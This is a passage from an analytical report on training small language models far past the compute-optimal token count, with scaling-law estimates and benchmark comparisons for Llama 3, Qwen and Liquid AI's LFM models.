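The last row takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the small model and 2.4 × 10²¹ for the larger one. An ordinary model of 5.1 billion parameters trained on 107 billion tokens would reach 2.21, the floor that the genome-sized model approaches but never reaches.

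The law from Li and colleagues predicts that the loss of a 750-million-parameter model falls by 12% between 15 billion and 36 trillion tokens, similar to the 14% on the curve above. Only the proportions are comparable, because they measured loss in bits per character on a separate collection of text. Under either law, the loss at 36 trillion tokens is only about 1% above the floor.

The last row, however, extrapolates far past the evidence. The longest controlled runs near this size used 375 billion tokens (Sardana and colleagues) and 512 billion (Li and colleagues), and 36 trillion is about 70 times the longer of these. The curve also falls by only 0.009, or 0.4%, between 15 and 36 trillion tokens, which is less than the 0.7% error in the successful prediction by Gadre and colleagues. The law can show roughly where the curve flattens, but not whether the last 20 trillion tokens help at all.

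Training a model of this size for so long can still make economic sense if enough people use it. The small model uses about 7 × 10⁹ fewer operations per token served than the 4.4-billion-parameter alternative, so it makes up for its extra training compute after serving about 22 trillion tokens. By the rule given earlier, it would have to serve about 1.7 quadrillion tokens, or 46 for each training token, to use the least total compute of any model size at that loss. Measuring in dollars instead of operations would lower both thresholds considerably, because generating text uses the hardware so inefficiently.

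The curve also gives an estimate of how much more data a genome-like model would need if, as Cotra worried, it had to train much closer to convergence. Under this law, cutting the data penalty to a tenth takes about 540 times as much text. Going from 15 billion to 36 trillion tokens, or 2,400 times as many, removes 94% of the penalty. If a compact model had to train that close to convergence to be useful, it would need hundreds or thousands of times as much data as the 20-to-1 rule gives. The 47 runs do not show that a compact model would have to, since they measure how well ordinary networks predict text.

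## Llama 3 8B: 15 trillion tokens

On 18 April 2024 Meta released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It had trained each on about 15 trillion tokens, ten times the 1.5 trillion used in the longest of the 47 runs by Sardana and colleagues. Llama 3 8B made extreme overtraining widely known, because a large company had now done it with a model meant for everyday use.

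### From one trillion tokens to fifteen

Meta had been moving this way for a year. *LLaMA* (2023), the paper on its first Llama models, noted that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, and reported that a 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion. Llama 2, also from 2023, used roughly 2 trillion tokens at every size. Meta's (2024) announcement of Llama 3 described the new dataset as seven times larger than Llama 2's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical report published that July, gives 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, a little over eight times as many.

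| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

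The compute figures come from C ≈ 6 × P × D. Under the 20-to-1 rule, D is 20 × P, so C is 120 × P². The 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Llama 3 8B would therefore be enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is very close to Llama 2 70B. Meta thus used about as much compute on its smallest language model of April 2024 as on its largest of the year before. This is still about four billion times less than the genome anchor's median.

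Llama 3 8B used more processor time, relative to the 70B model, than the formula suggests. Meta's model card lists 1.3 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors for the 8B and 6.4 million for the 70B. By the formula, the larger model needs almost nine times as much compute, but it took only about five times as many processor hours.

### What log-linear improvement means

Meta reported that both models kept improving "log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens. This means that each doubling of the training text brings the same gain, but takes twice as many new tokens as the doubling before.

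Meta gives 200 billion tokens as the compute-optimal amount for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 15 trillion is a little over six doublings beyond that. Going from 200 to 400 billion takes 200 billion extra tokens. Going from 7.5 to 15 trillion takes 7.5 trillion, or 37.5 times as many, for the same improvement, and the next equal step would take another 15 trillion. Each additional token helps less, but performance does not plateau.

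Under the scaling law, each doubling of training tokens lowers the loss by less than the one before. With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling from 200 to 400 billion tokens lowers the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by 0.034, while doubling from 7.5 to 15 trillion lowers it by only 0.009. Meta's announcement refers to "model performance" without naming a measure. If it meant test scores, its claim may be consistent with the scaling law, since Sardana and colleagues found that a given drop in loss raises scores more when the loss is already low. A gentle curve can also look like a straight line over a limited range.

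Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in Patel's podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, released with the models, that Meta had expected the 70B to level off more than it did, but "even by the end it was still learning". Meta stopped training it because it wanted the processors to test ideas for Llama 4. The expectation that it would level off is surprising, since the 70B had only about ten times the compute-optimal number of tokens, a ratio at which earlier experiments had found steady gains. The 8B is more informative because it had nearly a hundred times its compute-optimal number.

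### The price of a small model

Meta acknowledged that a larger model could match the 8B with less training compute, but accepted the extra because small models are more efficient to run. By a rough estimate from the refitted scaling law, a compute-optimal model of about 34 billion parameters, trained on about 640 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth of what Meta used. It would also take four times as much compute per token to run. These numbers are extrapolations, like the earlier figures from this law for very long runs.

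Nathan Lambert concluded from the release that developers now had to train on all the data they had or fall behind the competition (*Llama 3*, in his newsletter Interconnects, 2024).

### Seventy-five times or ninety-four

Commentators described Llama 3 8B as trained on 75 times the compute-optimal number of tokens. The figure comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who divided the model's 15 trillion training tokens by 200 billion, Meta's estimate of the compute-optimal number. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 160 billion tokens for 8 billion parameters, which makes the ratio 94.

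The whole difference comes from the starting point, since 200 billion tokens for a model this size is 25 tokens per parameter. Meta did not explain the 200 billion figure in its announcement. It may be the recommendation for a 10-billion-parameter model that *LLaMA* had cited a year earlier, applied to a slightly smaller one. Meta also wrote that performance kept improving with "two orders of magnitude more data", which rounds 75 up to 100. Any of these figures is accurate enough for judging how far past the efficient point the model was trained.

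### Meta's own scaling study

Meta ran its own experiments to choose the size of its largest model, the 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP. For each budget they fitted a parabola to the losses of the different sizes and took its lowest point as the compute-optimal model. They then fitted a power law to the number of tokens at those points:

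D = 0.29 × C^0.53

Tokens and parameters would grow at the same rate if the exponent were exactly 0.5, but at 0.53 tokens grow slightly faster, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the compute budget. The team extrapolated the law to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and got a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. That is 41 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual ratio, and the model they trained has 39.

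That ratio is uncertain, because the largest experiment used a budget almost 4,000 times smaller than the one the law had to cover, and the published constants do not reproduce the result. The formula with those constants gives about 10.5 trillion tokens and a model of some 600 billion parameters, or 17 tokens per parameter. Rounding has a large effect because the exponent applies to so large a number, but even the most favourable rounding of both constants gives only 14.3 trillion tokens. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues also gives about 17 tokens per parameter at this size. The uncertainty did Meta little harm, because its team found that the loss curves flatten around the minimum as budgets increase, so a model somewhat off the best size performs almost as well.

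An exponent of about 0.54 reproduces Meta's 402-billion-parameter result and implies about 180 billion tokens for a model of 8 billion parameters. That is close to the 160 billion tokens that the 20-to-1 rule gives, even though the ratio for the 405B is 41. By Meta's law, Llama 3 8B was trained on about 80 times the compute-optimal number of tokens.

The same report states that the smaller Llama 3 models, trained far past that point, "perform better than compute-optimal models at the same inference budget". This is almost guaranteed, because two models of 8 billion parameters take the same compute to run, and the one trained on 80 times as much text should predict better. The comparison leaves out the 80-fold difference in training compute. Meta could justify the extra training compute because it serves so many people. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta's ratio of inference compute to training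 compute was probably much higher than most other companies'.

### Results against Llama 2

The 8B drew attention mainly because of its scores. Meta tested the models before fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Some of the results are below, as percentages.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 66.6 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 69.7 |
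| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems) | 61.1 | 38.1 | 47.0 | 65.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.6 | 53.7 | 67.6 | 85.3 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 87.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 75.7 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 73.1 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 58.4 | 37.9 | 49.8 | 70.2 |

Llama 3 8B beat Llama 2 7B on all eleven tests on the card and Llama 2 13B on nine. Llama 2 70B beat it on every test except BoolQ, sometimes by a wide margin. Zuckerberg called the 8B "nearly as powerful" as the largest Llama 2, and corrected Patel when Patel said it was better. The comparison with the 70B is unusually useful because the two models used almost the same training compute. Llama 2 70B had a near-optimal split between size and text, and it came out ahead despite its older data and tokenizer. The 8B trailed it by 9 points on TriviaQA and lost even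 to the 13B there, as one would expect if a small network has less room to store facts.

Fine-tuning reversed the ranking. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B beat that of Llama 2 70B on all five tests Meta reported, scoring 68.4% against 52.9% on MMLU and 62.2% against 25.6% on HumanEval, a coding test. But fine-tuning lowered Llama 2 70B's MMLU score by about 17 points and raised Llama 3 8B's by two, so much of the reversal reflects Llama 3's better fine-tuning, which used more than 10 million examples annotated by people.

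More tokens were only one of several changes to the training itself:

- Meta filtered its text more carefully, removing near-duplicates and training classifiers on Llama 2's judgements of quality. It also included four times as much code.
- The new tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and packs more text into each one, 3.94 characters on a sample of English against 3.17 before. Fifteen trillion of the new tokens hold as much English as almost 19 trillion of the old.
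- The model has a billion more parameters than Llama 2 7B and trained on passages of 8,192 tokens, twice as long as before.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* credits the gains mainly to better and more varied data and to the larger scale of training, without assigning a share to each. In one experiment, the 8B was sensitive to the choice of text. When the team ended the 8B's pre-training with practice questions from two mathematics tests, its results on held-out questions improved by 24.0% on one test and 6.4% on the other, while the 405B's results hardly changed.

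Other developers' models also suggest that token count alone doesn't explain performance. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists leaderboard scores beside token counts. Llama 3 8B scored 13.41, well above Llama 2 7B at 8.72 but below Llama 2 70B at 18.25. Falcon-7B, with 1.5 trillion tokens, scored lower than MPT-7B with 1 trillion. Qwen 2 7B, for which the table has no token count, scored 23.66.

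In Interconnects, Lambert multiplied training tokens by active parameters for a range of open models and found that MMLU scores largely followed the product. He saw no sign that Meta used compute more efficiently than others and concluded that it just seemed to have more. By that measure, the 8B's MMLU score of 66.6% is roughly what a developer could expect from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and the main effect of overtraining was to put that compute into a smaller model.

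### Whether models are undertrained by 100 to 1,000 times

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, drew a bolder conclusion. He pointed out that the compute-optimal point doesn't show how much a model could still learn. Since the 8B was still improving at 75 times that point, he thought the language models in everyday use were "nowhere near their point of convergence". The Decoder took the headline of its article from his conclusion, *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*.

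The lower end of his range has good support. Llama 3 8B was still improving at about 94 times the 20-to-1 ratio, and Sardana and colleagues' smallest model was at 500 times. The upper end, 1,000 times or more, is beyond both. An 8-billion-parameter model would need at least 160 trillion tokens to reach it, more than four times as many as the largest small-model runs have used.

How much a developer would gain from so much text is another matter. The refitted law gives these losses for a model of 8 billion parameters:

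| Tokens | Multiple of the 20-to-1 amount | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 1 | 2.157 |
| 16 trillion | 100 | 2.021 |
| 160 trillion | 1,000 | 2.004 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.991 |

The first hundredfold increase in training text removes about 81% of the loss that extra text can remove. The next tenfold increase removes another 11%, which lowers the total loss by less than 1%. A developer with a hundred times the compute could instead train an 80-billion-parameter model on 1.6 trillion tokens. The same law predicts a loss of 1.967 for that model, which is lower than the smaller model could reach with any amount of text.

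Karpathy was probably right that ordinary models stop far short of convergence, but calling them "undertrained" overstates the missed opportunity. Most developers had stopped early because they could gain more by using the compute elsewhere. The multiple he gave also depends on the model's starting point. Llama 2 7B already had 290 tokens per parameter, so a hundredfold increase would have meant 200 trillion tokens, while Llama 3 8B got only 7.5 times as many tokens as Llama 2 7B.

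### Llama 3.2 1B and 3B

Zuckerberg told Patel that 8 billion parameters was still too many for some uses and that he would like a model of 1 or 2 billion, or even 500 million. Meta released two smaller models on 25 September 2024. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists them at 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters, trained on "up to 9T tokens".

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 hours |
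|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | up to 7,300 | up to 6.6 × 10²² | 370,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | up to 2,800 | up to 1.7 × 10²³ | 460,000 |

The 1B was trained on fewer tokens than Llama 3 8B, yet it has almost four times as many per parameter, and its size is much closer to the genome anchor's 750 million parameters. But neither the 1B nor the 3B is a clean example of a small network that learned from text alone. Meta made them by removing parameters from a larger trained network, which is called pruning, and then used distillation to recover the lost performance. In distillation, a small model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next token, which gives it more information than the single token that actually came next. Meta used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as the larger models.

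The formula therefore misses some of the compute that went into the small models. It leaves out the compute that trained the larger models and the 86,000 processor hours that Meta spent generating their probabilities, which is about a tenth of the time spent training the small ones. The 70B could not have processed all 9 trillion tokens in 86,000 hours. Even at the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, it could have processed only about 2 trillion.

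## Qwen2.5 and Qwen3: 18 and 36 trillion tokens at every size

The Chinese company Alibaba releases each generation of its Qwen language models in many sizes. The smallest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-0.6B, has about 600 million parameters, a fifth fewer than the genome anchor assumes. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, as many as its 235-billion-parameter flagship. That is at least four times as many tokens as Llama 3.2 1B received, though Qwen3-0.6B is half the size. Qwen3-0.6B is also a simpler case, because the Qwen team describes ordinary pre-training on text and does not mention pruning a larger network.

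### Compute for the small models

The table applies C ≈ 6 × P × D to the small Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it uses the 0.49 billion parameters listed in *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a study of small-model training, and assumes the model was trained on all 18 trillion tokens of the Qwen2.5 corpus. The last column gives the model a developer could have trained with the same compute under the 20-to-1 rule.

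| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20-to-1 rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute-optimal model for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18 trillion | 37,000 | 1,800 | 5.3 × 10²² | 21 billion parameters |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 3,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 33 billion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 1,100 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 55 billion |
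| Qwen3-4B | 36 trillion | 9,000 | 450 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 85 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 225 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 120 billion |

Qwen3-0.6B took about 1.5 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 7B, and about two fifths as much as GPT-3, which has almost 300 times as many parameters. The refitted scaling law predicts that a model with 3.5 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens would reach the same loss with about an eightieth of the compute. It also predicts that Qwen3-0.6B is within about 1% of the lowest loss possible at its size.

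Alibaba could train the small models on this many tokens because they used little of the total compute. Counting only active parameters for the two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-0.6B took about 0.7% of the pre-training compute of the eight models in the report, and the four smallest together took about 17%. A developer that has already collected and filtered 36 trillion tokens for a flagship model needs little extra compute to train a tiny one on the same text. The small models also have a use that larger ones cannot serve. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the 0.5B and 1.5B Qwen2 models as designed for smartphones, earphones and smart glasses.

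The parameter count slightly overstates the effective size of the smallest models. Qwen2-0.5B stores 896 numbers for each of the 151,646 tokens in its vocabulary, or about 136 million parameters, more than a quarter of the model. The compute formula still applies because the model uses this table both to read tokens and to score candidates for the next one, but the rest of the network has only about 350 million parameters.

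Other developers have trained small models on far fewer tokens. *IronLLM* (2026) trained a family of small models for devices on 6.2 trillion tokens, about a sixth of Qwen3's number, from a pool of nearly 20 trillion. The paper argues that a small model has limited capacity and benefits more from well-chosen text than from volume. Mistral reportedly trained its Ministral 3 models, of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens (*Memory vs. Context?*, 2026).

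### Three stages of pre-training

Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen3 models in three stages. In the general stage, each model trained on more than 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages, in passages of 4,096 tokens, to learn language and general knowledge. The reasoning stage added about 5 trillion tokens of higher quality, with a larger proportion of science, mathematics, code and synthetic text, and Alibaba lowered the learning rate faster than before. In the long-context stage, the models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens in passages of 32,768 tokens. Three quarters of the texts were between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens long.

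Under the 20-to-1 rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens in total. Even the long-context stage, the shortest of the three, used many times that number, and the reasoning stage used about 400 times as many.

The Qwen team doesn't say what share of the corpus is synthetic, meaning written by a model. It says only that Qwen2.5 and its specialised mathematics and coding versions produced "trillions" of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code. Two trillion, the least that could mean, would be just under 6% of the corpus, and the true share could be much larger. Trillions more came from PDF documents written by people, which one Qwen model transcribed and another cleaned up. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which grades the company's openness, credits Alibaba for disclosing the size of its data and the sources of its synthetic text,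 but gives it no credit for explaining how it processed the data.

Synthetic text also adds compute that the formula for the small model leaves out. A model with 72 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole pre-training of Qwen3-0.6B. The Qwen3 team does not give the size of the models that wrote its synthetic text, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes Alibaba using 72-billion-parameter models to write synthetic text for the previous generation. This compute is shared among all the models that train on the text, so only a small part of it belongs to the 0.6B model, but that model is still learning partly from a larger model's writing and not from human text alone.

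### Whether every size saw the whole corpus

The Qwen3 team states that "all Qwen3 models" trained on more than 30 trillion tokens in the general stage and that all of them went through the long-context stage. The three stages add up to about 36 trillion tokens. This is fairly strong evidence that every size received about that many, although the team gives no table of token counts by model, and *Memory vs. Context?* still describes the number as what the models "reportedly" received.

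Some caution is reasonable because an earlier statement of this kind was only loosely true. Yang and colleagues wrote in their introduction that all Qwen2 models trained on over 7 trillion tokens, but their table of model sizes lists 7 trillion for the 1.5B, 7B and 72B models and 12 trillion for the 0.5B. It lists another 4.5 trillion for the mixture-of-experts model, which started from the trained 7B.

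It is also unclear how many of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens were repeated. The team says it collected twice as many tokens as for Qwen2.5, which suggests mostly new text, but it does not say whether the reasoning stage reused documents from the general stage. Repetition would not change the compute, but it would probably reduce what the model learned.

The token count is less certain for Qwen2.5. The team reports that its pre-training dataset grew from 7 to 18 trillion tokens, but its account of pre-training does not say that each of the seven open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on all of it. *L20-Edu-135M* found no token count on the 0.5B's model card either. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on only 12 trillion tokens, as it did the model's predecessor, the ratio would be about 24,000 tokens per parameter instead of 37,000. The ratio could also be higher than 37,000,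 since the smallest Qwen2 model trained on more text than the larger ones. In either case, Alibaba overtrained the model more than a thousandfold.

Yang and colleagues relaxed their quality threshold to enlarge the Qwen2 dataset from 7 to 12 trillion tokens, and found that a model trained on the larger set was not significantly better. They used the larger set for Qwen2-0.5B but kept to 7 trillion tokens for the larger models to save compute. They suspected that more data does not necessarily help, but the result is also about what the refitted scaling law predicts. For a model with 500 million parameters, the predicted loss is only 0.3% lower at 12 trillion tokens than at 7 trillion, even if the added text is as good as the rest.

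### Base-model scores at matched sizes

Base models have not been post-trained, so their scores are the best guide to what pre-training achieved. The Qwen3 team tested both generations with the same procedure on 15 tests, and Qwen3 scored higher on all 15 at each of the four small sizes. Scores on seven of the tests are below, in percent, with Qwen2.5 before each arrow and Qwen3 after it.

| Test | 0.5B → 0.6B | 1.5B → 1.7B | 3B → 4B | 7B → 8B |
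|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 47.5 → 52.8 | 60.9 → 62.6 | 65.6 → 73.0 | 74.2 → 76.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 20.3 → 41.5 | 45.1 → 54.5 | 56.3 → 72.6 | 70.4 → 78.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 41.6 → 59.6 | 68.5 → 75.4 | 79.1 → 87.8 | 85.4 → 89.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 19.5 → 32.4 | 35.0 → 43.5 | 42.6 → 54.1 | 49.8 → 60.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 29.8 → 36.6 | 43.6 → 55.4 | 54.6 → 67.0 | 63.4 → 69.8 |
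| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 12.1 → 31.0 | 32.8 → 50.7 | 47.5 → 67.7 | 63.6 → 76.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 24.8 → 26.8 | 24.2 → 28.3 | 26.3 → 36.9 | 36.4 → 44.4 |

Many of these gains are large, but the doubled token count may not explain them. Performance was also limited at the smallest sizes. After 36 trillion tokens, Qwen3-0.6B scored barely above the roughly 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-choice questions.

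Each Qwen3 model is larger than its Qwen2.5 counterpart, by about 13% for the 1.7B, 14% for the 8B, 22% for the 0.6B and 33% for the 4B. The gains on MMLU increase in the same order, at 1.7, 2.7, 5.3 and 7.4 points. Four pairs are too few to prove a pattern, but the scaling law also suggests that the extra parameters matter more than the extra tokens. With the refitted coefficients, going from 0.49 to 0.6 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.031, while going from 18 to 36 trillion tokens lowers it by about 0.007.

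Neither change seems big enough to explain a score that doubled on BIG-Bench Hard. Alibaba changed much else between the two generations:

- The corpus covers 119 languages instead of 29, which probably explains much of the gain on MGSM.
- The team labelled over 30 trillion tokens for subject, educational value and other qualities, and used the labels to choose the mix of individual texts instead of whole sources.
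- The new synthetic text includes questions and answers, which resemble the format of many tests.
- The networks themselves differ. Qwen3 normalises some of the values inside its attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones, to keep training stable. The 0.6B also has 28 layers, against 24 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The published scores cannot separate these causes from the token count. That would take runs that vary the number of tokens within one recipe.

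### Comparisons at equal compute and equal size

The Qwen3 team also describes its 1.7B, 4B and 8B models as comparable to the Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B models. If the Qwen2.5 models did see all 18 trillion tokens, each Qwen3 model trained on twice as many tokens with a little over half the parameters, so its compute, P × D, was only 13 or 14% higher. The Qwen3 models scored higher on 8 of the 15 tests against the 3B, 14 against the 7B and 10 against the 14B.

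The scaling law predicts that the larger model would be ahead, with a loss of about 2.09 for 3 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens, compared with 2.14 for 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3's better data and training methods probably made up the difference. The larger Qwen2.5 model still scored higher on MMLU in all three pairs, which fits the earlier evidence from Llama that a bigger network can store more facts.

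Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 can be compared at exactly equal sizes. The 7B model's training data grew from 7 trillion tokens to as many as 18 trillion, and its score rose from 43.5 to 49.8 on MATH and from 70.3 to 74.2 on MMLU. Its scores fell slightly on two common-sense tests, from 80.7 to 80.2 on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues, and from 77.0 to 75.9 on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous word refers to. The 1.5B model improved by 13 points on MATH and not at all on WinoGrande. The Qwen2.5 team had concentrated its new data on knowledge, code and mathematics, and the scores rose mostly in those areas. If more text alone had caused the gains, the common-sense scores should have risen too, unless models of these sizes had already reached their limit on such tests.

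Qwen2-7B also did better than Llama 3 8B, though it has fewer parameters and was trained on less than half as many tokens. It scored 70.3 against 66.6 on MMLU, 80.2 against 55.3 on GSM8K and 43.5 against 20.5 on MATH. The choice of training text can matter more than a twofold difference in its quantity, at least on math tests.

### Larger teachers after pre-training

The assistant versions of the small Qwen3 models are weaker evidence about overtraining than the base versions, because larger models helped to train them. Alibaba post-trained its flagship in four stages: fine-tuning on long worked solutions, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, training to answer with or without a visible chain of reasoning, and reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. For the dense models from 0.6B to 14B and the smaller mixture-of-experts model, Alibaba replaced these stages with what it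 calls strong-to-weak distillation.

The small model first learned from answers written by larger models. The team then distilled Qwen3-32B or the 235B flagship into it, using answers the small model wrote itself. The team reports that distillation gave better results than the four-stage training and used about a tenth of the processor time.

A test score for the assistant version of Qwen3-0.6B therefore reflects both its own pre-training on 36 trillion tokens and skills it learned from a model more than 50 times larger. Alibaba has released the base versions from 0.6B to 14B, so researchers can measure the effect of pre-training alone.

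### What Alibaba has disclosed about the 2026 models

In early 2026 Alibaba released four small Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The 0.8B is closer than any other Qwen model here to the genome anchor's 750 million. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gave it 9 points on an index that combines many tests, against 32 for the 9B.

Alibaba has published little about how it trained the Qwen 3.5 models and has not disclosed their training data. The model cards describe the architecture in detail but are much less useful for estimating compute. If the 0.8B model had trained on 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3, it would have received 45,000 tokens per parameter and taken about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, but that token count is only a guess.

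Even if Qwen3.5's token count were published, it would be harder to interpret than the earlier counts. The models trained on images as well as text from an early stage, so some of their tokens represent parts of images, while the scaling laws discussed so far come from text and code. Most of their layers also use a substitute for standard attention that takes less compute.

Qwen3-0.6B remains the best-documented Qwen model near the size of the genome anchor's model, even after Alibaba's later releases. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*, reported in August that Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active for each token, and that Alibaba would also release a 27-billion-parameter version. In November, *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) noted that Alibaba had not posted a technical report for the Qwen3.8 family on the preprint server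 that hosts its earlier ones. In December, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model for local use, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Both the 27B and the 35B are much larger than the genome anchor's model.

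## One-billion-parameter models with very different token budgets

Alibaba changed so much else between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 that comparing their scores doesn't show what the extra tokens contributed. Models from three other developers make the causes of score differences easier to separate. Liquid AI, which builds language models for phones and laptops, kept the same network design while nearly tripling the training tokens. Meta trained a model on about a ninth as many tokens as Qwen3 and chose the text with unusual care. Hugging Face released the datasets it used.

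| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-350M (Liquid AI) | 350 million | 11 trillion | 31,000 | 2.3 × 10²² |
| LFM2-700M | 700 million | 11 trillion | 16,000 | 4.6 × 10²² |
| LFM2-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 11 trillion | 9,400 | 7.7 × 10²² |
| MobileLLM-R1-950M (Meta) | 949 million | 4.2 trillion | 4,400 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| SmolLM2 (Hugging Face) | 1.71 billion | 11 trillion | 6,400 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
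| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 3.1 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,600 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| LFM2.5-230M (Liquid AI, 2026) | 230 million | 19 trillion | 83,000 | 2.6 × 10²² |
| LFM2.5-350M | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 5.9 × 10²² |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 13,000 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 1.5 billion active | 38 trillion | 25,000 | 3.4 × 10²³ |

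According to Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the dense LFM2 models were trained on 10 trillion tokens, then on 1 trillion more of higher quality and in longer passages. *SmolLM2* (2025) gives about 11 trillion tokens for the model of the same name. For SmolLM3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 8 trillion tokens in the first stage and 3.2 trillion in the later ones. The two largest budgets come from Liquid AI's model cards for *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base* and *LFM2.5-8B-A1B*. LFM2.5-8B-A1B is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters in total, but the table counts only the active ones.

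LFM2.5-230M was trained on more tokens per parameter than Qwen3-0.6B, but with only a fifth as much compute. Of the models here with published token counts, LFM2-700M is the closest in size to the genome anchor's model.

### From 10 to 28 trillion tokens at Liquid AI

The cleanest comparison is between LFM2-350M and LFM2.5-350M, which have the same size and network design. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-350M*, from March 2026, reports both models' scores on ten tests. The scores on seven of them are below, in percent.

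| Test | LFM2-350M (10 trillion) | LFM2.5-350M (28 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 27.6 | 30.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.0 | 77.0 |
| IFBench (following harder instructions) | 18.2 | 40.7 |
| CaseReportBench (extracting data) | 11.7 | 32.5 |
| BFCLv3 (using software tools) | 23.0 | 44.1 |
| BFCLv4 (using software tools) | 12.3 | 21.9 |

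The knowledge tests barely moved, while several of the others roughly doubled. The extra tokens are probably not the main cause of the large gains, because the refitted scaling law predicts that going from 10 to 28 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a 350-million-parameter model by only about 0.012, or half a percent. Liquid AI also added large-scale reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. It says that for its 1.2B model, this training began with instruction following and then branched into reasoning, mathematics and tool use. If it trained the 350M model similarly, the scores rose most in the skills it rewarded.

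Even the 0.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro is too small to interpret. The technical report gives LFM2-350M 15.9% on the same test, so a change in testing procedure moved that model's score by 3.4 points.

The 1.2B model seems to have gained much more. Liquid AI reported 19.7% on MMLU-Pro for LFM2-1.2B and, in *Introducing LFM2.5*, 44.4% for the assistant version of LFM2.5-1.2B. The two scores also come from different testing procedures, but Liquid AI ran Qwen3-1.7B through both, which gives a rough control. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.0% and then 42.9%, so the procedure alone is unlikely to explain a 25-point gain. On GPQA, however, Qwen3-1.7B gained 7 points between the two tables, as much as Liquid AI's own model.

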